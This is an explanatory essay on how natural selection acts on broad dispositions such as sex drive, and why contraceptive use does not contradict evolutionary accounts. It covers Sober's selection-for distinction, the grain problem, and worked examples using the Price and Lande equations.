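# Natural selection on broad dispositions, and behaviour outside the ancestral environment

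## The question and the biology it needs

Natural selection is the process by which an inherited trait becomes more common because its bearers leave more offspring than others in the population. Evolutionary psychologists hold that it shaped human motives, including sexual desire and the pursuit of status, as well as human bodies. Contraception seems hard to reconcile with this. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) puts the world average at slightly above two children per woman, and two thirds of people live where the average is below two. Nearly 78 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 who wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2024 used a modern method, according to the UN estimates in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*. If selection favours reproduction, why do so many people deliberately have fewer children than they could?

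The psychologist Steven Pinker described the puzzle in *Against Nature*, an essay for the magazine Discover that disputed a slogan from the sociobiology of the 1970s: that the brain is a "fitness maximizer", or that people strive to spread their genes. Pinker pointed out that people use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy, watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate, and put off having children to climb the corporate ladder. He found attempts to explain such behaviour as spreading genes strained, such as the idea that celibate people make up for having no children by helping to raise nieces and nephews. But he was equally unwilling to conclude that human behaviour has nothing to do with biology.

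In Pinker's own explanation, which he credits to the anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, genes influence how a brain develops but cannot themselves see the world or move muscles. The person with that brain wants health, sex, friends and children. In past conditions, people with these wants tended to leave more descendants, so the wants spread, although nobody had to care about descendants as such. Conditions have since changed much faster than brains. He points out that before effective contraception, people found it difficult to postpone children and could convert status and wealth into more and healthier children.

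The journalist Robert Wright gave much the same reply in *The Moral Animal* (1994), in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. In Wright's account, selection worked mainly by making people love sex and then love the baby that arrives nine months later, whether or not they expected to, rather than by giving them an overwhelming conscious desire for children. These feelings were enough until contraception allowed people to have sex without having babies.

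Caplan doubts the premise that sex drive was the only motive that led people to reproduce. He writes that most women and even a majority of men admit to some degree of "baby fever", and that the Bible repeatedly promises descendants as numerous as the stars. The scriptural passages are weak evidence about how many children any individual wanted to raise, and one of Caplan's readers replied that people with such a craving would not take up contraception so readily. Baby fever is the better objection. If many people want a child directly, contraception leaves that motive intact. Still, people can want a child without wanting as many as possible, and a couple can satisfy that wish with one or two.

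### How natural selection works

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, they survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. In a hypothetical example from Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, some ancestral humans found the smell of dung disgusting and others found it appetising (variation). Those who found it appetising ate it, caught more diseases, had less energy for finding food and mates, and sometimes died young, so they left fewer children (a difference in reproduction). Children tended to react to dung as their parents did (inheritance), so each generation contained fewer dung-eaters, until none remained.

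Natural selection requires neither planning nor competition for scarce resources. Lewontin noted that it occurs even between two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, provided that one strain divides faster. Any inheritance that makes offspring resemble their parents is enough, including cultural inheritance, so genes are not strictly necessary.

Lewontin's wording requires a correlation between parents and offspring in reproductive success itself, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this requirement is too strong. Suppose tall people in one generation have more children than short people, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if, by then, height no longer affects the number of children. Offspring must therefore inherit the trait, rather than reproductive success. This means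 the conditions always apply to a particular trait, and the choice of trait matters a great deal.

In most biological cases the inherited differences are in gene variants, alternative versions of the same stretch of DNA. For example, many people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as they grow up, but people with certain gene variants keep producing the necessary enzyme as adults. Lala and Feldman (2024), in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, describe evidence from ancient DNA that dairy farming came first and the variants spread afterwards, because dairying had made them useful.

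### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring of the bearers of a trait or gene variant, usually relative to the population average. Biologists use several more specialised versions as well, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, sort by purpose. In the simplest case, that of organisms that reproduce without sex, the arithmetic is short. If *p* is the share of the population with a given variant, *w* the fitness of that variant and *w̄* the average fitness, then the expected share in the next generation is

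*p′ = p × w / w̄*

Suppose that half the population has a variant whose bearers have an average of 2.2 surviving offspring, while everyone else has an average of 2.0. The population average is 2.1, so the variant's share rises from 50 per cent to about 52.4 per cent in one generation. After ten generations at the same rates, it is about 72 per cent. Sexual reproduction makes the calculation more complicated, but the principle is the same.

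Fitness is an organism's expected number of offspring, which can differ from the actual number. Identical twins can have the same fitness even if one dies in a road accident before having children and the other raises four. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition. *Evolvability* (2024) calls this the tautological problem. Many philosophers of biology avoid it by treating fitness as a tendency to leave offspring, which actual numbers reflect only imperfectly.

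The timing of reproduction can matter too. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but each day the faster type doubles while the slower type grows by a factor of about 1.41. So when some people in a growing population have children much later than others, counting children per person misses the advantage of having them earlier.

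Inclusive fitness also includes a trait's effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Pinker's example is the honeybee's barbed sting, which tears the worker's body apart when she uses it. Her death helps to protect the queen, who carries copies of the genes behind the sting, so those genes can spread. A human example is an aunt who helps to feed her sister's children. Her relatedness to a niece is one quarter, compared with one half for a child of her own, so two additional surviving nieces count for as much as one child. This is one reason to share Pinker's doubts about the celibate uncle. To make up for three children he never had, he would need to add six surviving nieces and nephews who would otherwise have died or never been born.

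### Heritability

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to genetic differences. The version that matters for predicting selection is narrow-sense heritability:

*h² = V_A / V_P*

Here *V_P* is the trait's total variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the mean, and *V_A* is the part that comes from genetic effects that add together. Researchers often estimate heritability from twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example in which the heights of identical twins correlate at 0.95 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55. Identical twins share practically all their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 0.8. This calculation assumes that both kinds of twins have equally similar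 environments, which critics dispute.

Breeders use heritability (*h²*) to predict how far a trait will move under selection, with the equation *R = h² × S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the population average, and *R* is how far their offspring differ from it. If the heritability of height is 0.8, parents who are 2 centimetres taller than average will have children about 1.6 centimetres taller than average. If it is zero, choosing tall parents will not make the next generation taller.

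Heritability describes variation in a population, not an individual. If genetic differences account for 80 per cent of the variation in height in a forest of oaks, Cosmides and Tooby remark, it does not follow that the oak in your yard is "80% genetic". The tree needs both its genes and sunlight to exist. Heritability can also change while the genes stay the same. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* describes research that found the heritability of young children's IQ was higher where their environments varied less. A large environmental change, such as the arrival of contraception, could therefore alter the heritability of family size.

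Genes can play a large part in producing a trait whose heritability is low, though people often assume otherwise. The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *How heritability misleads about race*, gives the example of the number of fingers on a human hand. Genes direct the growth of five fingers in almost everyone, but most departures from five come from accidents and problems in fetal development, so heritability is almost certainly very low. Heritability can also be high for a trait that genes don't produce. When only women wore earrings, the heritability of wearing them was high because whether someone did so correlated with their chromosomes.

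Selection can lower heritability. When a better design of retina spreads until everybody has it, people no longer differ genetically in whether they have it. Cosmides and Tooby expect complex adaptations in general to have low heritability for this reason. (An adaptation is a feature that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors to reproduce.) So if nearly everyone has a sex drive, a heritability near zero for having one would not be evidence against selection having produced it. Differences in its strength may still be heritable, and selection could act on those today.

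The opposite mistake is to think a trait is genetic because it runs in families. Lala and Feldman recall early models by Feldman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza in which children acquired a trait from their parents through culture alone, yet the trait appeared highly heritable. People could easily make this mistake about family size, since parents pass on religion and opinions about children along with their DNA.

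### Immediate and evolutionary causes

There are two good answers to the question of why someone ate a doughnut. One is that it was sweet and she enjoys sweet things. The other is that ancestors who enjoyed sweet things ate more ripe fruit, in surroundings where fruit was scarce and nourishing, and so left more offspring. Biologists call the first the proximate, or immediate, cause and the second the ultimate, or evolutionary, cause. Both can be true, and the evolutionary cause need not be in her mind at all.

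Pinker found the linguist Derek Bickerton mixing up the two in a book review. Bickerton had written that birds that mate outside the pair usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replied that birds know nothing of family planning. They want to mate, and that desire exists because it led to offspring. On this view, human adulterers differ from the birds chiefly in knowing where babies come from and having the means to prevent them. Tooby and Cosmides make the same point when they call organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers.

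### The claim in three steps

Pinker's and Wright's replies to the contraception puzzle both rely on a distinction between dispositions and specific behaviours. A disposition is a lasting inherited tendency, such as sex drive, that produces different behaviours in different circumstances. A specific behaviour is one thing that a disposition leads someone to do, such as taking a contraceptive pill.

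1. Selection favoured broad dispositions in ancestral environments, the past conditions that shaped each adaptation.
2. Those dispositions produce new behaviours in new conditions.
3. Selection had no chance to act on the new behaviours before they existed, and has had little time since.

"Coarse-grained selection" is a handy description of this pattern, not an established technical term.

The claim that selection favoured broad dispositions would be weaker if, in populations without contraception, people with more sexual partners or higher status had no more surviving children than others. It would also be weaker if people had a much narrower disposition, such as an inherited desire for as many descendants as possible. Baby fever is a little closer to such a desire than the broad dispositions are.

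If contraceptive use is a new behaviour produced by old dispositions, we would expect people who use contraception to still want sex about as much as anyone else. If desire had faded wherever births fell, a different explanation would be needed. The explanation would also be in doubt if small families were not a reproductive loss. Parents with two well-provided children might end up with more grandchildren than parents with six poor ones, in which case contraception would serve fitness and there would be no loss of fitness to explain.

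The point about time combines two claims, the first stronger than the second. The first is that selection could not act on a behaviour before anyone performed it. This is close to a matter of logic, and the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, makes it exact. The second is that selection has had little time since then, which is a factual matter and depends on the behaviour. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, two or three generations ago, but people practised withdrawal long before that, and selection could have acted on any inherited differences in their readiness to do so. Cosmides and Tooby argue that there have been too few generations to build circuits suited to industrial life, since even fairly simple changes can take tens of thousands of years. However, the milk-digestion variants spread within the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, so the argument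 holds better for complex new machinery than for shifts in the frequency of existing variants. Selection on heritable differences in how much people want children would need no new machinery, and evidence that variants associated with larger families are becoming more common would show that selection has already begun to act.

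## Which trait does selection act on?

When we say that selection favoured a trait, we can describe the trait broadly or narrowly, and the breadth of the description is its grain. Take a man in an ancestral population who had many children. We could describe the disposition behind his success as "seeks sex", as "seeks sex with fertile-looking partners" or as "seeks sex that leads to conception". If his partner is fertile and they have no contraception, all three descriptions predict the same behaviour. In other situations they differ:

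| Disposition | Fertile-looking partner, no contraception | Partner clearly past childbearing | Fertile-looking partner on the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks sex | Interested | Interested | Interested |
| Seeks sex with fertile-looking partners | Interested | Not interested | Interested |
| Seeks sex that leads to conception | Interested | Not interested | Not interested |

Only the third disposition would make the use of contraception puzzling. But if every partner in the ancestral population had been fertile, a man would have had the same number of children whichever of the three dispositions he had. What would then make one of them the trait that selection favoured?

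### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes traits that cause reproductive success from traits that accompany it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms in a population to reproduce more successfully, and selection *of* anything that becomes more common as a result. For example, hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, pumping and thumping both become more common, so there is selection of both. But there is selection for pumping alone, because only the pumping helps the animals survive.

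Sober also illustrates the distinction with a toy. It contains a stack of disks with holes, large in the top disk and smaller in each disk below. Inside are large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow balls stop in the middle and the red balls stay on top. The balls end up sorted by colour as well as size, but only their size makes a difference, so a large ball painted green would still stay on top.

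Sex drive is a harder case than the toy. A ball's size and colour are separate properties, whereas seeking sex led to children because some of the sex led to conception. Sober defines a trait as an adaptation for an effect if the trait evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it had that effect. This definition distinguishes a trait from its effect, so sex drive can be an adaptation for conception without being a desire to conceive.

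"Seeks sex that leads to conception" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that the man's sex drive tended to produce children, which is compatible with "seeks sex". Or it may mean that he could also tell sex that could lead to conception from sex that could not, and preferred the former. The fact that sex produced children is no evidence that anyone had this ability and preference.

Biologists can estimate the separate effects of two traits that usually, but not always, occur together. Jeler's *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection* describes a laboratory study by Candolin of the water boatman, an insect whose males disrupt each other's attempts to mate. Large males had more success in this competition. Males with large palae, the claw-like segments on their front legs, had less success than other males of the same body size. Because larger males also tended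 to have larger palae, the two effects offset each other, and pala size showed no overall relationship with mating success.

If we measure both traits in standard deviations, the arithmetic is

*S_pala = β_pala + r × β_body*

Here *S_pala* is the overall relationship between pala size and relative mating success. Each *β* is the effect of one trait on that success while the other trait stays constant, and *r* is the correlation between the two traits. As an invented example, suppose *β_pala* is −0.2, *β_body* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.8. Then *S_pala* is −0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25), which is zero, even though larger palae reduce mating success when body size stays constant.

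This method fails when the correlation is perfect. If every large male had large palae and every small male had small ones, researchers could not compare males of the same size with different palae. They would have to vary the traits independently in an experiment, or find a population in which the traits were not perfectly correlated.

### Dividing an organism into traits

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, an essay criticising the anthropologist Paul Turke's approach to human behaviour, points out that an organism can be divided into traits in infinitely many ways. Someone could treat the left ear and the right knee as one trait, but it would be no use to a biologist. Only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions correspond to adaptations.

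Symons gives a hypothetical example of an adaptation, in which men evolved to find certain physical signs of fertility in women attractive. For this to be true, ancestral men who responded more strongly to these signs must have had more children because of that response, rather than for some unrelated reason.

Hypotheses about which trait selection acts on can be more or less specific. One is that men find younger women more attractive than women of 50. A more specific one is that men respond to particular features, such as skin texture or the proportions of the face. Symons prefers specific hypotheses because they are easier to test.

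He adds that selection can only have produced a mechanism that responds to visible features that correlated with a woman's age over many generations, not one that detects age itself. The same reasoning applies to fertility, and even more strongly to conception, which nobody can see at the time. This supports describing the selected trait as "seeks sex with fertile-looking partners" rather than "seeks sex that leads to conception".

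Selection on a trait also requires that at least some inherited changes alter the trait without doing so much harm elsewhere that they cancel the benefit. Lewontin called this condition quasi-independence.

In the flour beetle *Gnatocerus cornutus*, another of Jeler's examples, mandible size is hard to separate from abdomen size. Males with enlarged mandibles are better at fighting other males, so they mate more. But the genes involved also tend to produce smaller abdomens, even in females, which never grow enlarged mandibles. Female relatives of these males therefore tend to have room for fewer eggs, unless a variant arises that enlarges the mandibles without shrinking the abdomen.

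Selection could have acted on the strength of sex drive only if there were inherited differences in sexual desire that left people's other motives mostly unchanged. Such differences seem plausible. Selection for seeking conception itself would have required inherited differences in how people responded to the prospect of conception, independent of how much they wanted sex, which would be more unusual.

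### Can there be selection for only one of two inseparable traits?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought that the theory of natural selection gives no way to draw these distinctions. Sober sets out the main argument of their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) as follows. Suppose that exactly the same organisms in a population have trait T and trait T\*, as with pumping and thumping.

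1. If there is selection for T but not for T\*, certain statements about what would happen in other circumstances must be true. For example, if the two traits came apart, T would spread and T\* would not.
2. Such statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection is for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
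5. Therefore, it is false that there is selection for T but not for T\*.

The first premise reflects a difficulty with the phrase "selection for". In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, Sober (2008) reports that the phrase creates what philosophers call an opaque context. In such a context, replacing one description with another that applies to exactly the same things can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, there may have been selection for pumping blood but not for making thumping noises, even though the same animals do both.

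Animal breeding illustrates the second premise. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also ended up with animals that had floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini point out that we can ask the breeders, and so we know that they didn't select for floppy ears. Natural selection has no breeder to ask. A law that linked one trait rather than the other to reproduction could also determine which trait was selected for, but they think that no such law exists, because whether a trait is useful depends so heavily on the organism and its surroundings.

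Sober accepts that natural selection has no mind and that claims about selection for a trait imply claims about other circumstances. He rejects the second and fourth premises. He considers R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio an example of a law. Suppose that 60 males and 30 females mate at random and have 180 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average three offspring and the females average six. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, parents who produce daughters will have twice as many grandchildren per child as parents who produce sons. In any population that meets these conditions and has more males than females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

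Biologists usually call Fisher's account a model rather than a law, and Sober thinks it is true as a matter of mathematics. If a real law must rest on observation, as some philosophers would say, then the second premise fails instead, because we can use Fisher's model to work out what would happen in other circumstances even though it isn't a law in that sense.

Sober's other reply is that selection for a trait is a causal relation, and scientists know how to test causal relations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini themselves explain that people can find out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes them tipsy by trying each without the other. Biologists can run similar tests on organisms. If two genes always occur together, they can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare the results. They could in principle muffle a heart without stopping it from pumping. Designing these experiments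 takes a mind, but the causes they uncover were already operating before anyone tested for them.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that Sober and other critics have misread them. They say that there is a fact about which trait causes reproductive success and that scientists can often discover it. They object to the theory of natural selection, which in their view covers only correlations between traits and success. When two traits always occur together, they correlate equally with success.

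They also object to Sober's definition, which Godfrey-Smith had more or less adopted in *It Got Eaten*, his review of the book in the London Review of Books. They argue that if "selection for a trait" just means that the trait causes reproductive success, such selection cannot explain anything, just as John's being a bachelor does not explain why he is unmarried.

Neither reply is a serious objection. Biologists want to explain why a trait is common now. Hearts are common because pumping blood helped earlier animals to reproduce and their offspring inherited hearts. This explanation is not true simply by definition, since a useful trait can also die out through bad luck. When traits are correlated, natural selection can work without anything identifying which one is the cause. The same is true of the toy, where a large ball stays on top because it doesn't fit through the holes.

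Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also object to the toy on the grounds that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A cook sieving flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober agrees that we have to decide whether a ball "wins" by reaching the bottom or by staying on top, but either way the result depends on size, not colour.

In any case, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini concede everything the claim about sex drive requires. They accept that polar bears are white partly because whiter bears more often crept up on prey unseen, and they call tracing such causes natural history. Whether ancestral people with more sexual desire had more children because of it is the same kind of question.

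Nobody can experiment on ancestral people, but Symons regards new environments as natural experiments that help to reveal how old adaptations work. Contraception is one example. If people who use it still want sex, their desire does not depend on the prospect of conception. This is direct evidence about desire today, but only indirect evidence about which differences between our ancestors affected how many children they had.

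### The grain problem

In 1999 the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths raised the grain problem as a challenge to evolutionary psychology. Many evolutionary psychologists expect the mind to consist of specialised mechanisms, or modules, each solving a particular problem our ancestors faced. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, give the example of choosing a mate. This could be one problem or several, such as finding someone of the opposite sex, someone likely to have children and someone who would be a good parent. Finding someone likely to have children could itself involve separate judgements of youth, health and status. If no level of description is more correct than the others, we cannot count problems to work out how many modules to expect.

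Sterelny (1995) had already raised a similar doubt about research on sex differences in spatial skills. The researchers assumed that hunting posed different spatial problems from foraging. Sterelny saw little reason to believe this, since our ancestors' "hunting" may have been a mixture of trapping small animals and scavenging big ones.

Human fear combines a broad response with some narrow triggers, a combination nobody could have predicted from a list of ancestral dangers. According to Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, humans have much the same fear response to every kind of danger, whereas many other animals respond quite differently to predators in the air and predators on the ground. Some of the triggers for human fear are much more specific. We are primed to react to crude snake-like shapes, but most other things frighten us only after relevant experience.

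Griffiths suggests that which trait selection acts on depends partly on how organisms develop. If no inherited change can alter the response to snakes without also altering the response to big cats, snakes and big cats pose a single evolutionary problem. This is much the same idea as quasi-independence. If the two responses can develop separately, and separate responses are more useful, selection can divide that problem into two.

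Atkinson and Wheeler argue that a problem can explain a mechanism without circularity, even if we have to know about the mechanism before we can say what problem it solved. Evolutionary explanations, they reply, have never required a description of the problem that is wholly independent of the organism. Organisms change their own surroundings, and much of a person's environment consists of other people who are also evolving. When some people become better at cheating, for example, others face a new problem of detecting them.

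However, Atkinson and Wheeler think the grain problem is worse than Sterelny and Griffiths realised, because an organism's parts are also nested. They quote Lewontin's question about whether the unit of evolution is the leg, the foot or a single toe. So identifying the mechanism first doesn't solve the problem, because we still have to decide what counts as one mechanism.

They nevertheless believe that researchers can live with the problem by working in both directions, from ancestral problems to mechanisms and from mechanisms back to problems. One of their examples is the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. When they wrote, neuroscientists disagreed about whether it responded specifically to social threats or to danger in general. Brain studies can help to resolve this dispute about grain. More recently, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argued in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should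 Abandon Modularity* that the whole debate about whether the mind consists of modules rests on a confusion.

The claim about sex drive does not depend on how many modules the mind contains. But the grain problem means we cannot conclude that our ancestors evolved a mechanism for seeking conception just because they needed to conceive. A broad desire for sex could have met the same need.

Griffiths calls the human fear response the outcome of "very coarse-grained selection", meaning that one response serves for many dangers. The ecologist Richard Levins used "coarse-grained" to describe environments instead. He called an environment coarse-grained if an individual spends most or all of its life in one type of patch, as a caterpillar might on a single plant, and fine-grained if the individual moves through many types, as a bird might while looking for food. A disposition such as sex drive can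 be broad in either kind of environment.

### A test for grain

To choose between descriptions of a trait, we can ask which heritable alternatives existed and which property caused some to be passed on more than others. Selection cannot have acted on a property that didn't vary between individuals.

Selection for "seeks sex" would be between people with more sexual desire and people with less. If those with more desire had more surviving children because of it, selection favoured stronger desire. Selection for "seeks sex with fertile-looking partners" would be between people who respond to signs of fertility and people who respond less or not at all. Ancestral populations included adults past childbearing age, so the two groups could have had different numbers of children long before contraception. Selection could have acted on both the strength of desire and its direction, so there is no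 need to choose between the two descriptions.

To see whether selection acted on the trait "seeks sex that leads to conception", we have to compare two people who are equally attracted to fertile-looking partners, one of whom also avoids sex that cannot lead to conception. Without contraception, they would have behaved differently only in unusual circumstances, such as when a partner looked healthy but was infertile. Even then, the more selective person would have needed some way to tell that conception was impossible. Selection would therefore have had very few differences in behaviour to act on.

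A desire for children, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to know which act of sex will lead to conception. People could have inherited more or less of this desire, the "baby fever" that Caplan describes, and it could have affected how many children they had wherever they had some control over births, even if only through withdrawal.

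## Why selection cannot act on a behaviour that never occurs

In a population without contraceptives, one person might have been willing to use them and another unwilling, but the difference would not have affected how many children either had. The Price equation shows why selection could not have acted on this difference. Later equations built on the same foundation show how willingness to use contraceptives could still have become more or less common before anyone had the chance to use them.

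### The Price equation

The Price equation, from George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970), splits the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it in a few lines of algebra.

Each parent has a trait value *z* and a number of surviving offspring *w*. The offspring may differ from their parent, and *Δz* is the average difference. To keep things simple, suppose that every child has only one parent. (For sexual reproduction, we can count successful eggs and sperm instead of children.)

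1. A parent adds *w × (z + Δz)* to the offspring generation's total for the trait.
2. To find the offspring's mean, we average these contributions over all the parents and divide by the mean number of offspring, *w̄*. If *E* stands for an average over the parents, the offspring's mean is *[E(wz) + E(wΔz)] / w̄*.
3. Subtracting the parents' mean, *z̄*, gives the change: *[E(wz) − w̄z̄] / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄*.
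4. The expression *E(wz) − w̄z̄* is the definition of the covariance between *w* and *z*, so we can write

*Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄*

The selection term is the covariance between parents' trait values and their number of offspring. It is positive if parents with higher trait values tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. The other term, transmission, covers any systematic difference between parents and their own offspring.

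Suppose that four parents have trait values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and have 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring respectively. The parents' mean trait value is 2.5. If all the offspring are exactly like their parents, their mean is 2.875, so the mean has risen by 0.375. The covariance between trait value and number of offspring is 0.75, and dividing it by the mean number of offspring, 2, also gives 0.375. But if each parent's offspring are halfway between their parent's value and the old mean of 2.5, the transmission term is −0.1875, and the mean rises by only 0.1875.

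Gardner also writes the covariance as a product:

*Cov(w, z) = b × Var(z)*

Here *b* is the slope of the straight line that best predicts number of offspring from the trait, and *Var(z)* is the trait's variance. Let *z* be 1 for a person who takes the contraceptive pill and 0 for a person who doesn't. In 1800, *z* was 0 for everybody. Its variance was therefore zero, and so was its covariance with number of children, even though some people had ten children and others had none. This is true whatever we assume about genes, mating or the effects of the pill.

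The transmission term may have been nonzero when the pill arrived. Suppose that nobody in one generation takes it and 40 per cent of their children do. Every parent has a *z* of 0, so the selection term is still zero and the transmission term accounts for the whole rise. Queller (2017) notes in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* that this term can include the effects of a change in the environment. A new behaviour can therefore become common in one generation without selection for it. Selection can act only when there are both users and non-users, who may then have different numbers of children.

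The Price equation is true by definition and makes no predictions, and some biologists think it is empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballers' joke that a team will win the next match by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly this. The equation's lack of predictions doesn't weaken the argument about contraception, which only requires that selection on taking the pill was zero when nobody took it. We need data to estimate how strong that selection is today.

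A heart's thumping covaries with reproductive success just as its pumping does, so a covariance is not enough to establish what caused what. Luck can also produce a covariance, unless *w* is the expected number of offspring.

### From selection to evolution

Selection could not act on taking the contraceptive pill in 1800, because nobody took it. But genetic differences that would have made some people more likely to take it could have existed then, and could have been correlated with the number of children people had for some other reason, so selection on those differences was not necessarily zero.

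To deal with this possibility we need to separate selection from its genetic consequences, as Lande and Arnold (1983) do in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Selection acts on the traits organisms have, whatever the origin of those traits, and researchers can measure its effect within a generation. Whether the next generation changes genetically also depends on heritability. The breeder's equation gives the response as *R = h² × S*, where *h²* is heritability and *S* is the Price equation's selection term, *Cov(w, z) / w̄*. In the example of the four parents, *S* is 0.375, so with a heritability of 0.5 the response is 0.1875, as before.

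Queller derives the breeder's equation from Price's by replacing each parent's trait value with its breeding value, the part of the trait that it passes on to its offspring. The tendency of offspring to fall back towards the average is then already part of the calculation, so it becomes reasonable to ignore the transmission term. If the genes affect fitness only through the trait, the response is

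*R = b × V_A / w̄ = (b × V_P / w̄) × (V_A / V_P) = S × h²*

where *V_A* is the additive genetic variance and *V_P* the total variance. But the same genes often affect several traits, and then the assumption fails. For example, a gene variant that raises sex drive might also affect how willing somebody would be to use contraceptives.

The geneticist Russell Lande published a version for several traits in 1979, which Hansen and Houle, in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, call the Lande equation:

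*Δz̄ = Gβ*

Here *Δz̄* is a list of the changes in the traits' means. *β* is a list of selection gradients, each of which is the effect of one trait on relative fitness while the other traits stay constant, as in the study of water boatmen. *G* is a table of the traits' additive genetic variances and the covariances between them. With two traits, as LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* sets out, this amounts to

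*R₁ = V_A1 × β₁ + C × β₂*

*R₂ = V_A2 × β₂ + C × β₁*

The genetic covariance, *C*, is positive if gene variants that increase one trait tend to increase the other. If the second trait has no effect on fitness, *β₂* is zero, but the trait still changes by *C × β₁* each generation. Biologists call this a correlated response.

LibreTexts describes Wilkinson's laboratory experiment on stalk-eyed flies, which have eyes at the ends of long stalks. In two populations, Wilkinson measured 50 males in each generation and bred from the 10 with the longest eye-stalks for their body size. In two others, he bred from the 10 with the shortest. He picked the females at random. After ten generations, the average ratio of eye-stalk to body length was 1.29 in the males bred for long stalks and 1.14 in the males bred for short ones. The females also diverged, to 0.90 and 0.82, a correlated response, since Wilkinson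 never selected on their eye-stalks.

A correlated response can move a trait in the opposite direction from the one direct selection favours. LibreTexts describes 634 medium ground finches, of which 15 per cent survived from 1976 to 1977. Heavier birds and birds with deeper bills were more likely to survive. Among birds of the same weight and bill depth, a longer bill was, if anything, a slight disadvantage, with a selection gradient of −0.144. Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because the genes for long bills tended to occur with those for heavy bodies and deep bills.

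If the researchers had measured only bill length, they would have concluded that long bills helped finches survive. Lande's equation can separate direct from indirect selection only for measured traits (Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, 2014). Research on contraception has the same problem. If people who use contraceptives have fewer children, this may be partly because they already wanted fewer.

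### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the equations apply to sex drive and contraception. In a population without contraceptives, people have an average of 2 surviving children. We measure sex drive in standard deviations (SD), so its variance is 1. Its heritability is 0.3, and each additional SD of sex drive adds 0.4 children. Then

*S = 0.4 × 1 / 2 = 0.2*

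*R = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 SD per generation*

After ten generations at this rate, average sex drive would be 0.6 SD higher. The rise could not continue for ever, because selection tends to use up the genetic variation it acts on. Also, at some point the harm from fights, disease and neglected work would presumably outweigh the reproductive benefit of a stronger sex drive.

The next example is the inclination to use contraceptives, meaning how readily a person would use them if they were available. We can also measure this in SDs, based on how much people would differ if they had access. While there are no contraceptives, this inclination has no direct effect on how many children a person has, so its selection gradient is zero.

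Suppose, however, that some of the gene variants that increase sex drive also increase the inclination to use contraceptives, perhaps because people who want sex more often have more reason to want it without a pregnancy. Let the genetic covariance between the two be 0.05. The selection gradient for sex drive is 0.2, so the inclination changes by

*0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 SD per generation*

This change is small, but it would add up to 0.1 SD over ten generations, before anyone had used a contraceptive. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* the inclination but no selection *for* it. The change also does not depend on how contraceptives will eventually affect the birth rate. If the genetic covariance were −0.05, the inclination would fall by 0.01 SD per generation instead.

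Now contraceptives become available, and the average falls to 1.6 children. Each additional SD of inclination reduces the number of children by 0.3, and the heritability of the inclination is 0.2. When few children die young, the number of children is a good measure of selection, and Mikhailova (2023), in *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans*, considers it the most accurate one for modern populations. Leaving correlated traits aside,

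*S = −0.3 × 1 / 1.6 = −0.1875*

*R = 0.2 × −0.1875 = −0.0375 SD per generation*

After three generations, about as long as the pill has been available, the inclination would be 0.11 SD lower. If the inclination follows a bell curve and everybody above a certain point on it uses contraceptives, that drop would reduce use from 80 per cent to about 77 per cent. The arrival of contraceptives would have raised use from zero to 80 per cent much faster than selection could reduce it. A modest change in price, religion or law could easily outweigh three generations of selection.

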